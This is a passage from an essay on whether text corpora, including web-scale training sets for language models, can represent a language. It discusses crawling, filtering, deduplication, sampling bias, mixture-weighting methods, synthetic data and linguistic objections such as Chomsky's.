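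A stronger argument for size is that most words are rare. Sinclair notes that 35,065 of the 69,002 different word forms in the Brown corpus occur only once, while a lexicographer needs at least 20 examples for even an outline of how a word behaves. Phrases need far more text. If two words each occur 20 times per million, Sinclair estimates that it takes about 20 million words of text to find 20 examples of them together, and about 200 million for a phrase of three such words. A large corpus also dilutes oddities, since a long novel can distort a corpus of a million words but hardly affects one of a billion.

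### From the monitor corpus to the web

Sinclair's alternative to a balanced corpus was the monitor corpus, which adds the same kinds of language at regular intervals while software records changes in vocabulary and phrasing. In the version that Váradi describes, the corpus grows until it reaches a kind of saturation. After that, a program examines new text and keeps only the parts that differ significantly from what is already there. Such a corpus would catch new words but would not reliably show how often people use the old ones, because the program would discard most ordinary language.

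By the early 2000s the web held far more text than any corpus, and some researchers proposed treating it as one. Advocates of the idea admitted that the web represents only itself, but argued that nobody could say exactly what other corpora represented either. *The ‘body’ and the ‘web’*, a retrospective on the movement, recalls "false starts, disappointment and disillusion", and argues that the idea changed what linguists could mean by a corpus.

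Sinclair did not accept the web as a corpus. He argued that its dimensions are unknown and constantly changing, that nobody designed it for studying language, and that it was "not at all clear what population is being sampled". Although he was the best-known advocate of very large corpora, he still wanted someone to choose the kinds of text that went into them.

Developers of language models had a more practical reason to use the web, since no other source could supply trillions of tokens. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, made from 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages. A little over half of the tokens are English.

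### How a web corpus is made

Building a web corpus starts with a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find others. Most developers of openly documented corpora rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new collection of a few billion pages every month or so. The web is much larger, so Common Crawl has to choose which pages to collect. It ranks websites by harmonic centrality and takes more pages from those with high scores, as Stefan Baack explained in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a 2024 report for the Mozilla Foundation.

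To calculate a site's harmonic centrality, a program counts the links needed to reach it from every other site and adds up the inverses of those counts. If three sites link directly to a newspaper and four more reach it in two steps, the newspaper scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. A village choir's site scores 1 if its only link comes from a parish page that nobody links to. The measure favours sites that other site owners know about, and a site's score is only loosely related to how many people read it.

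Next, an extraction program has to guess which parts of a downloaded page are the main text and which are menus, advertisements or cookie notices. It may look for regions with a lot of text and few links, for example. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran three extraction programs on the same 10,000 archive files from a 2025 crawl. Two produced about 54 billion English tokens each, while the strictest, Trafilatura, produced 35.5 billion. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports a bigger gap, with about 100 billion tokens per crawl from simple extraction and 45 billion from Trafilatura.

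Extraction settings can exclude whole kinds of language. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) set Trafilatura to leave out tables and readers' comments to avoid clutter in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, but comments are often among the most conversational text on a web page. They also dropped documents of fewer than 500 characters, which would remove most short messages.

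Another program then identifies the language of each document, usually from short sequences of letters, and gives a confidence score. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, worked from almost 100 Common Crawl collections, in which about 40% of documents counted as English at a confidence threshold of 0.65. They found that the best threshold varies by language. Models trained on Arabic or Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, but the best threshold for Swahili was around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. If the program has no label for a language, it will discard text in that language or file it under another one.

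The last step before choosing among the remaining documents is to remove duplicates. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues broke each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity J of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so a technique called MinHash gives each document a fingerprint of 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Any one number matches between two documents with probability J, and the program treats them as possible copies if at least one whole group matches. The probability of that is

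1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% for documents that are half alike, 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9.

Much of the text collected from the web has to be removed. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from 252.6 billion documents in 104 Common Crawl collections. Filtering by length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.7 billion. Two-thirds of those were exact copies of another document, more often from a different crawl than from the same one. Removing them left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A final pass deleted long passages that recurred across documents, which cut the text by another 14% and left 9.7 billion documents.

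Removing duplicates also changes how much weight each text gets. A press release that 300 sites reprint then counts once, the same as a page that nobody copied. The number of copies is a rough clue to how widely a text circulated, though it often shows only that a crawler visited the same page repeatedly. Penedo and colleagues recorded this number and later used it, along with signs of quality, to decide which documents to repeat in training, and their models improved.

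Few developers publish token counts for every stage. Gowtham and colleagues, who work at a company called BluBridge, give them for 10,000 archive files from another 2025 crawl:

| Stage | Tokens left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 424.9 |
| Keeping only English | 80.8 |
| Rules against spam, repetition and clutter | 37.6 |
| Removal of duplicates | 27.2 |

The third figure is uncertain, because the removals they list add up to less than the total drop and would leave about 47 billion tokens. The last figure may come from a different sample of the same size. They set the other languages aside for separate use, but they discarded about two-thirds of the English text. On either figure, the loss of English is more than half. Collecting everything still involves a lot of selection, mostly by rules about length and repetition that nobody designed with registers in mind.

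The web part of the Olmo 3 collection came to 8.14 trillion tokens, and its makers narrowed this further to 4.51 trillion for training. They chose text mainly by topic and estimated quality, based on what produced better models.

### What size can and cannot correct

The law of large numbers applies to random samples, but a web corpus is not one. People choose what to put online and crawlers favour well-linked sites, so some kinds of text are more likely to be included than others.

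Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error. For any average that somebody estimates from a sample, the difference between the sample's average and the population's is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between the quantity and being in the sample. If texts with many passives are more likely to get into a corpus, ρ is positive for passives and the corpus will overstate their frequency. In a random sample ρ is zero on average. The formula is plain algebra and holds whenever the recorded values are correct.

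It also shows how large a random sample would be equally accurate. A random sample of m texts from a large population has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for m gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For a sample of 1% of the population and a correlation of 0.005, m is 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 in a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election, because people who intended to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are no more accurate than those from 400 people chosen at random.

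The share of the population in the sample matters, not the number of texts. With the same correlation, a sample of half the population is as accurate as a random sample of 40,000, and one of 90% is as accurate as a random sample of 360,000. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a 99% sample would be almost free of error even if it were somewhat biased, but warns against assuming the same of samples that are merely big.

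Training corpora contain far less than 99% of a language. If 400 million people each said 10,000 words of English a day, they would produce about 1.5 quadrillion words a year. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens would be roughly 1% of that, even if every token were a spoken word.

The correlation can also get worse as a corpus grows. If 90% of texts are conversations, as Biber estimated, a corpus with 1% of all texts and no conversations would put conversation's share at zero, an error of −0.9. The standard deviation is 0.3, so the formula gives a correlation of about −0.3. If the corpus then grew tenfold, until it contained every text in the language that isn't a conversation, the error would still be −0.9, because the correlation would move to −1 and cancel the gain from the extra text. By Meng's measure, a single text drawn at random would give a better estimate than either corpus.

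This is an extreme case, because most web corpora contain something like conversation in forums and comments. But it shows that adding text makes a corpus more balanced only if the text comes from the parts of the language that the corpus was missing. Meng also concludes that anyone combining sources should give small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests, which is a direct argument against mixing sources in proportion to their size.

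Sharoff's comparison suggests that very large corpora built in different ways don't resemble one another, and so that size alone doesn't make a corpus balanced. OpenWebText, the British crawl and Wikipedia each contain more than a billion words, but OpenWebText and the British crawl had different leading topics, and Wikipedia had much more than either about places and biological species.

Size didn't remove oddities either. The word "nigritude" had one of the most inflated counts in the British crawl because of a 2004 contest to reach the top of Google's results for a nonsense phrase. Programming manuals helped inflate the count for "library", which fell from 375,084 to 277,385 when Sharoff limited how much any one text could contribute.

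### Does more text mean more diversity?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, makes a related objection to web-scale training, that size doesn't guarantee diversity. Access to the internet is uneven, and young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of what is on it. Harassment drives some people off sites and into smaller communities, which crawlers that follow links tend to miss. Developers then delete pages that contain words from lists of obscenities, which can remove pages where gay and transgender people talk about their own lives.

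Each step favours people the previous one already favoured, so a larger crawl mostly adds more text from the same groups. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much data as they can document. Some practice has changed, at least on word lists. Gowtham and colleagues dropped a widely used list, relied on narrower rules that delete single lines, and ended up with more text and a better model.

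The best reply is that a language model doesn't need the right proportions in the way an opinion poll does. Meng's formula concerns a single average over the whole population, but once the context has shown that a text is a sermon, the proportions hardly affect the model's predictions. The model does need enough sermons to learn from, and a larger corpus supplies more of them. A register that makes up 0.01% of a corpus has 10,000 words in a corpus of 100 million words, the size of the British National Corpus, and 1.5 billion tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion.

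This reply is convincing for registers that are clearly marked and have plenty of text in the corpus, but it is weaker in two situations. First, when an opening gives little sign of its register, the corpus proportions still determine what the model predicts, as with the two-register corpus. Second, Meng's formula applies again inside each register. A billion tokens of forum posts can teach a model how forum users write, but if few older people post there, more posts from the same forums won't teach it how older people write.

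### Sites that refuse crawlers

What a crawler may collect also depends on permission from site owners, who use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers should skip which pages. The file can't block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to comply. Burchell and colleagues applied the rules after crawling, using the robots.txt files stored in their archived crawls to drop every page closed to all crawlers, to Common Crawl's crawler or to the Internet Archive's.

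Many more site owners began to refuse crawlers once they learned that companies were training models on their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked the rules of the sites behind C4, a widely used web corpus from 2019. Within about a year, robots.txt rules came to restrict at least 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Enforcement has also become stricter. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default for new customers. More than a million existing customers had already chosen to block them.

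The gap between 5% and 28% matters more than either figure because uneven refusals change a corpus's proportions. If owners refused at random, a corpus would lose a little text and keep its proportions. But suppose that news makes up 10% of the pages, and that half of the news sites refuse while everyone else consents. The corpus loses only 5% of its pages, but the share of news falls to 5.3%. A milder version of this effect had already helped to tilt Sharoff's British crawl toward educational and government sites, which had fewer restrictions on crawlers.

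Old crawls make up for some of the loss, since a site that disallows crawlers today may have allowed them in 2015. The Olmo 3 collection reaches back to 2013. But a developer who relies on old copies gets none of a site's new writing, while sites that still allow crawlers keep supplying fresh text. Sinclair's monitor corpus depended on taking in the same kinds of language at regular intervals, and a crawler that follows the rules can no longer do that for sites that now disallow it.

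## The case for choosing text by how well the trained model performs

Meng's formula is a serious problem for anyone who wants to describe English from a web crawl, but most developers of language models want whatever text yields the most capable model for the computing power they have. If training on a lot of program code helps a model answer more questions correctly, they will add code, even though most people never read any.

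Developers who work this way have to choose their tests before their text. *Olmo 3* describes a model intended to be good at science, medicine, mathematics and programming. Its developers assembled 43 tests with those subjects in mind and used them to make decisions about the corpus.

### Filtering for quality

Rules about length, spam and repetition remove the worst pages from a web crawl. To rank the rest, developers usually train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents into categories. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used WebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text and unfiltered web pages as examples of ordinary text, then favoured pages that resembled the good examples.

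What counts as quality therefore depends on the examples used to train the classifier. For Olmo 3, the examples of good text came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from three collections made up largely of chatbots' answers. The classifier scores a page by its words and short phrases, so a high score means the page sounds like an explanation, whether or not the explanation is correct.

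Other classifiers estimate educational value. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three classifiers, one of them for educational value, and assigned each document to a tier by its highest score. The top tier holds 14.5% of the tokens. Documents average about 1,030 tokens in the top tier and about 435 in the bottom tier, so longer pages tend to rank higher, and chat and other short messages probably rank lower.

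According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of Olmo 2 kept only the top-scoring 10% of a filtered crawl. For its successor, Olmo 3, the team sorted pages into 24 topics, ranked each page only against others on the same topic, and divided each topic into 20 tiers. The topics were in effect strata, so a classifier that gave recipes low scores could not remove all cooking pages. The team did not separate pages by format, however, so forum threads about cars could still lose out to articles about cars.

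They also found a better use for the scores than a simple cut-off. When they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% several times and filling the rest with single copies of lower-ranked pages gave a better model than taking the best quarter. In the final corpus a page could appear up to seven times. This method gives a text extra weight for its score, much as reception weighting does for its readers.

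Critics object that developers never define "quality", and quality filters can remove dialects along with spam. Developers mostly answer by pointing to how well the trained models perform.

### Testing text by training on it

In an ablation, developers train small models that differ only in their training text, then keep the text whose model scores best. This bases the choice of text on a measurement instead of on averaged opinions, which were used for the Brown corpus.

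Small models get most hard questions wrong whatever text they are trained on, so counting correct answers shows little about which text is better. Developers often measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead, expressed as a loss in bits per byte. Suppose the answer is "Paris", which takes up five bytes, and the model assigns it a probability of 1/32. The loss is five bits, or 1 bit per byte. If better text raises the probability to 1/16, the loss falls to 0.8 bits per byte, even though the model would probably still answer wrongly.

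The Olmo 3 team used a variant of this method for midtraining, a short stage after pretraining that uses text aimed at particular skills. To test a dataset, they trained an existing model further on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with the same model trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Multiple-choice questions that a chatbot wrote from Reddit discussions raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam, by 3 points. The team also tried five kinds of machine-written text from a company's collection, and four did worse than ordinary text.

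Some gains come from training on text that closely resembles the test. For each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, one team generated 100 similar problems with solutions. Training on these together with an equal amount of web text raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. It also raised the score on GSM8K, a separate set of school math problems, by 13.9 points, so the model had learned more than the style of one test. But both tests cover only mathematics, and neither measures whether the new text made the model better or worse at following a conversation.

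### Setting the weights by rule

Once developers have chosen their sources, they still need mixture weights. The cheapest way to get them is a formula. Temperature sampling raises each source's share p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one:

new share of source i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

With T = 1 the shares stay as they were, which usually means size-proportional mixing. As T increases, they move toward equality.

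Suppose a developer has text in three languages, with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, and sets T to 3.33. Raising each share to the power 1/T, or about 0.3, gives 0.969, 0.485 and 0.251. Dividing each result by their total, 1.705, gives new shares of about 57%, 28% and 15%. If the training run is as long as the collected text, it will go through the smallest language's text about 15 times and use less than two-thirds of the largest language's text.

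*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* lists the temperatures that developers have reported for multilingual models. The temperature was 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5 and 1.43 for mBERT. A temperature of 1.43 would turn the same three shares into about 80%, 16% and 3.5%. A related rule, UniMax, gives every source an equal share but limits how many times any one source's text may repeat.

These rules need no test scores, but T has to be guessed, and a value that suits a language with a moderate amount of text may repeat the text of a language with very little far too often.

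### Two nested problems

Choosing weights by performance means solving one problem inside another:

θ(w) = the θ that minimises w₁·L₁(θ) + w₂·L₂(θ) + … + wₙ·Lₙ(θ)

w* = the w that minimises L_val(θ(w))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lᵢ is the model's average loss on source i, and L_val is its loss on a validation set, meaning text or test questions kept out of training. The first line describes ordinary training with fixed source weights. The second describes choosing the weights that produce the model with the lowest validation loss.

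Finding the best weights directly would require a full training run for every candidate set, and few developers can afford more than one or two. They therefore test the candidates on much smaller models.

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an influential early method. They first trained a small reference model. They then trained a second small model and, at each step, compared its loss on every source with the reference model's. The gap is called the excess loss. Sources with a large excess loss got more weight in the next step, and the average of the weights over the whole run became the mixture for the large model. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* gives the objective, which in simplified form is

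minimise over θ the maximum over w of: w₁·(L₁(θ) − L₁(ref)) + … + wₙ·(Lₙ(θ) − Lₙ(ref))

Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is hard for any model to predict. Suppose the second model has a loss of 3.0 on web pages and 1.2 on code, and the reference model has 2.95 and 1.0. The excess loss is 0.05 for web pages and 0.2 for code, so code gets more weight even though web pages have the higher loss.

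DoReMi gives more weight to the source on which the model is doing worst, without using a validation set. This is closer to Biber's goal of covering every kind of text than to the goal of a high average score. In practice, the weights swung widely during training and took a great deal of text to stabilize.

### A method from 2026

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used to choose Olmo 3's mixture. The researchers drew many random sets of weights, centred on weights proportional to the size of each source, and trained a tiny model on each set. They found that three models for every source, plus three, were enough. For 24 topics that means 75 models, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, all 75 models together took about 0.004% of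 the compute needed to train the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens.

Next they score every tiny model on 52 tests of mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, and fit a curve for each test:

predicted loss on a test = c + exp(a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + … + aₙ·wₙ)

No mixture can bring the loss below the constant c. If a source has a strongly negative a, using more of it lowers the loss on that test.

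Finally, a program searches for the weights with the lowest average predicted loss, subject to a limit on repetition and a penalty for moving far from the size-proportional weights. The limit is wⱼ ≤ k·Nⱼ/R, where Nⱼ is the number of tokens in source j, R is the length of the training run in tokens and k is the number of passes allowed. Olmo 3 had 137 billion tokens of code for a run of 5.93 trillion, so with four passes code could make up at most 9.2% of the run. A moderate penalty gave better models than none, because the predictions contain errors and a search without a penalty favors weights whose loss is predicted too low.

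Chen and colleagues then trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Over a series of changes to the sources, their method gave results 11.6% better than mixing the sources in proportion to their size. Their best mixture matched the final performance of size-proportional mixing in a third of the training steps.

As the researchers raised the limit on repetition, software pages took a larger share and literature a smaller one. They conclude that literature had been included mostly because there wasn't enough of the more useful text. The compilers of the British National Corpus gave literature extra room because of its cultural influence, but under this method its share depends on how often pages about software may be repeated in training.

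### What goes into an open model's corpus

Few leading companies publish their mixtures, but the Olmo 3 team published theirs in full. The table compares each source's share of the text left after filtering and removing duplicates with its share of the pretraining corpus.

| Source | Share of collected text | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
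| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The method gave code almost five times the share it would have had if sources were weighted by size, and mathematics seven times, so the model trained on the code about three times over. Within the web pages, it also gave science, technology and software much more weight than they had in the crawl.

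The shares depend partly on how a program cuts text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) uses the same corpus with a different tokenizer and reports that code makes up 8.2%. Other developers choose different shares. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) puts code and mathematics at 15.0% of the first-stage corpus of SmolLM3, an open model from 2025, and at zero in C4.

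### Machine-written text

People wrote nearly all of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The team kept question-and-answer text and similar material for later, partly because it affects test scores so strongly that it would have made their other comparisons hard to interpret. About 57.5% of the 100 billion midtraining tokens came from sources the team labels synthetic, meaning machine-written, but these tokens make up only about 1% of the total across both stages.

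A year later the K2-Horizon team went much further, training four of its six models on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. Nearly 17% of the corpus consists of solutions to problems with the reasoning written out.

Synthetic text varies in how much of it comes from people. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a Yandex model, separates semi-synthetic text, which includes altered web pages and machine-written solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic text, in which a machine writes both the problems and the solutions.

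The K2-Horizon team made both kinds. They gave about 250 million existing mathematics problems to two language models and kept the reasoning and answers. They then had one of the models rewrite many of the solutions as study guides and as dialogues, such as debates, interviews and lessons. The dialogues alone came to 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as much conversation as volunteers recorded for the British National Corpus. But they are all about mathematics, and a model wrote all of them.

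Keeping such text varied is difficult. When the team asked a model to write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", a phrase the team deleted. To get more variety, they combined randomly chosen programming concepts, fragments of real code and settings such as difficulty and subject. They did not check most solutions for correctness, arguing that a mistake like 2 + 2 = 5 makes one token wrong but leaves the thousands of tokens around it useful.

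*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes an extreme case, a corpus written entirely by machine. The team generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The team had given those two models some extra training in answering questions, so familiarity with the format does not fully explain the gap. But neither of them was trained on ordinary web pages, and the team's own models did poorly on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

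The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety with each generation. Suppose people use a phrase once in every million words. If a model has learned that rate perfectly and writes a million words, there is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears, in which case a second model trained only on those words won't learn it. Mixing in enough human writing prevents this, which is one reason to keep a large share of it in the corpus.

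A corpus that is nearly half machine-written is hard to call a sample of any human population. The K2-Horizon team say they want to extend the model's range beyond natural text, because people seldom write down their reasoning step by step. That is a good reason if the aim is to improve the model's performance, but a linguist could not use the corpus to measure how people write.

### The validation set in place of the population

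The main objection to choosing weights by performance is that the validation set takes the place of the population the corpus is meant to represent. A model does best on language with the same make-up as its corpus, so a search for the best weights tends to return the proportions of registers that someone chose for the validation set. The match is loose because real models have limited text and training, but the choice of validation set still affects the result.

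*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, for example, compares several methods on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, using a validation set drawn from one of them, its general web pages. RegMix, which also fits a predictor to many small models, gave 87% of the weight to the web pages and 2% to Wikipedia. The researchers see this as overfitting to the validation set. They say the same of DoReMi, which gave the web pages 61%, but DoReMi's objective contains no validation set, so its preference must have another cause.

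The damage was small in this case. The RegMix mixture averaged 48.2% on 13 tests, compared with 48.5% for the team's own method, 47.8% for a model trained only on the web pages and 45.8% for hand-set weights. In a second comparison, centred on computer code and company emails, RegMix scored 33.2%, well below the 37.7% for hand-set weights.

Weights that work for small models can also fail for large ones. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures and predicted that the one that did best with models of 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and question-and-answer text help a small model quickly and then stop helping, while a larger model can keep learning from varied web pages, so the team chose a mixture with more web text. But the predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points, and the team got larger gains from adding new and varied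 text. This fits the earlier calculation that once a register has a modest share, increasing it adds little.

The chosen mixture depends on the tests used to choose it. When the Olmo 3 team replaced their tests with sets that emphasised general questions, mathematics or programming, they got a different mixture each time, and each improved performance on whatever the tests emphasised. Even the weights they chose for web topics made a small model worse on 13 of 54 tests. The tests are not a random sample of what people do with language, so a high average on them does not show that a model handles English well in general.

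The best reply is that every corpus needs some target. Brown's came from a conference, and Váradi's would come from a census. Olmo 3 at least publishes its list of tests, so anyone who disagrees with the list can change it and run the search again. It also held back four tests until the model was finished, to check that the model's abilities went beyond the tests used to choose the corpus. One of its measures is how well a model predicts logs of chatbot conversations. Some of these conversations come from real users, so they sample one way that people use language.

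The target can also be another model instead of a set of tests. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) weights the sources of training text so that the trained model comes to resemble a target model. A source's weight rises when the target model predicts that source better than the other model does. With the settings in the paper, an advantage of 0.5 in average log-probability multiplies a weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, before rescaling.

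A developer could apply the same method to the Japanese diaries by building a validation set with a matching mix of conversations and searching for the text weights whose trained model predicts it best. Doing this for all of English would first require a survey of everything English speakers say, hear, read and write. That survey would be far larger than the Japanese one.

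## The case that no corpus can represent a whole language

Some linguists think that even a complete survey of what English speakers say, hear, read and write would not represent English, because a language is not a fixed quantity of text. According to Lancaster University's course page *Sampling and Representativeness*, Chomsky argued that any corpus will be skewed because a language is infinite. It will miss some utterances because they are rare and some common ones by chance, and it will include some extremely rare ones several times.

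Every random sample has these faults, and they shrink as the sample grows. Sampling can also work when the range of possibilities is infinite. Suppose half of all sentences had one clause, a quarter had two, an eighth had three, and so on without end. There would be no longest sentence, but each length would have a definite share, and a few hundred sentences would be enough to estimate the shares of the common lengths.

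Sinclair's claim that an unlimited population has no "correct proportions" is harder to answer. It is true of the set of all possible sentences, because a sentence that nobody has ever said has no frequency. Váradi's reply, that people produce only a finite amount of language, works for a closed period, such as 1991 in Britain. It helps less with a language model, because people will use the model on sentences first produced after its developers collected the corpus. The developers have to assume that next year's language will be much like last year's, which is a safer assumption for grammar than for slang or news.

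Sinclair still told corpus builders to make their corpora as representative as possible. He pointed out that scholars in other fields also sample things that have no limits.

### How much a corpus has missed

It is possible to estimate how much of a language's vocabulary a corpus has missed by using only the corpus itself. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

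chance that the next word is new ≈ words seen exactly once ÷ total words

The Brown corpus has 1,014,312 words and about 50,000 different word forms, of which around 22,500 occur only once. Those single occurrences make up about 2.2% of the corpus, so if Francis and Kucera had kept sampling, roughly one word in 45 would have been new to it. Sinclair's count of 35,065 forms seen once, well above the usual figure, would make it one in 29.

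This works because the next word the compilers collect should behave much like one removed from the corpus. A removed word looks new to the rest of the corpus only if it occurred exactly once. Removing each of the 1,014,312 words in turn, then putting it back, would produce about 22,500 new words.

The estimate assumes that words turn up independently, but they come in clumps. A sample about pottery might use "kiln" five times, so "kiln" isn't among the words seen once, even though no other sample contains it. The chance of a new word in a fresh text is therefore higher than 2.2%. The estimate also applies only to more text of the same kind, edited American prose from 1961, and not to the conversations that Brown's compilers left out.

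About half of the word forms in the Brown Corpus occur only once. If that stayed true as a corpus grew, the next word would be a new form with probability V/2N, where V is the number of forms so far and N is the number of words. The vocabulary would then grow with the square root of the corpus size, and the chance of a new form would fall by the same factor. That chance would be about one in 450 at 100 million words, the size of the British National Corpus, and one in 170,000 at 15 trillion. These are rough extrapolations, and many of the new forms in a web crawl would be misspellings and product codes. A language model can also spell out an unfamiliar word from word parts in its vocabulary.

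So the open-endedness of a language is a small problem for words in a very large corpus, and a much larger one for sentences. Most sentences of more than a few words occur only once in any corpus, so by the same formula nearly every long sentence added to a corpus will be new. But a sample doesn't have to contain everything it represents. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions who weren't polled, and a language model gives probabilities to new sentences because it has learned patterns they share with the sentences it was trained on.

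### Language in the mind

Chomsky has a deeper objection, which adding more text cannot resolve. As Váradi explains it, a grammar is a theory of what speakers know, and a corpus records only how they used that knowledge, including when they were tired, distracted or interrupted. Chomsky later called the knowledge in a speaker's head I-language, for "internal", and the language outside it E-language, for "external", and thought only I-language was worth studying. On this view, even a perfectly proportional corpus of English would be a record of E-language, not of the knowledge linguists should study.

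Linguists are having the same argument about language models. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that the models are useless for linguistics because they analyse strings of words that people have already spoken or written. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues that a general-purpose network needs only a simple rule for reducing prediction errors and a corpus of language use to learn a language. Both are commentaries on *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026).

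The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks there is room for both subjects. In *Modelling Language*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a language is also a set of conventions a community shares, and that the best evidence for conventions is a record of what many people say and write. Chomsky objects that such languages have arbitrary borders, since some German dialects are closer to Dutch than to other German dialects. Grindrod replies that economists study wages in the North of England although somebody has to decide where the North begins. I find this convincing as a defence of corpora, but a compiler who sets out to represent "German" still has to say which dialects count.

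Researchers can also learn from a model whose corpus represents no language well. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, point out that many linguistic theories are claims about what is necessary, for example that nobody could learn certain patterns without an inborn constraint. If a model without the constraint learns the pattern, that counts against the claim, even if the model works nothing like a brain. They set a higher standard for models meant to explain how people use language. These models must take the same type of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour, so the choice of text matters for them.

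### Language models or corpus models

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) proposes replacing the term "language model" with "corpus model", arguing that developers model the text they collected. Its main argument is that success with program code doesn't show that a programming language has no grammar, since its designers wrote the grammar down. Models of the time often wrote programs that failed to solve the problem, but they rarely made syntax errors. In one set of tests, only about 3% of a model's answers to introductory problems failed because of syntax errors. By the same reasoning, success with English isn't evidence that English doesn't depend on rules of grammar, although some researchers treat it as such.

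This is a good argument against drawing conclusions about grammar from a model's success, but it doesn't support the new name. A model that writes legal programs nobody has written before has learned something about the programming language that goes beyond the programs in its corpus.

Veres has a better argument about filtering. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who defends statistical models against Chomsky, holds that linguists should study how people actually use language, including "the uncertain, ambiguous, noisy speech of others". Yet developers discard much noisy text. The paper introducing the Pile uses "high-quality" 33 times without an explicit definition, and other developers have scored web pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. Veres argues that if actual use is the standard, developers have no good reason to throw out text that looks unedited, and may be "smuggling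 grammaticality in by the back door".

Someone who only wants a useful chatbot can ignore this, but someone who agrees with Norvig and also filters text by its resemblance to Wikipedia can't. Removing cookie notices and duplicate pages is easy to defend, but favouring text that resembles Wikipedia applies a standard closer to a copy editor's taste than to a native speaker's judgement, which is Chomsky's test of grammaticality. Speakers of a dialect find their own sentences acceptable, yet a filter that favours encyclopedia articles can discard them. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that automatic quality filters disproportionately mark text in non-standard varieties as low quality.

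Grindrod replies to Veres that developers usually train a model further on other material, so the finished model no longer purely reflects its first corpus. They also judge it on tasks that they try to keep out of the training text and use techniques that discourage memorising, because a model that could only recite its corpus would be a failure.

The point about unseen text seems right to me. If a model trained on half of a newspaper's archive predicts the other half well, it models more than the half it was trained on. But the test shows only that it has learned how that newspaper is written, and it might still be bad at predicting what people say in telephone calls. A model represents the population that its corpus in effect samples, which is larger than the corpus but can be much smaller than the language.

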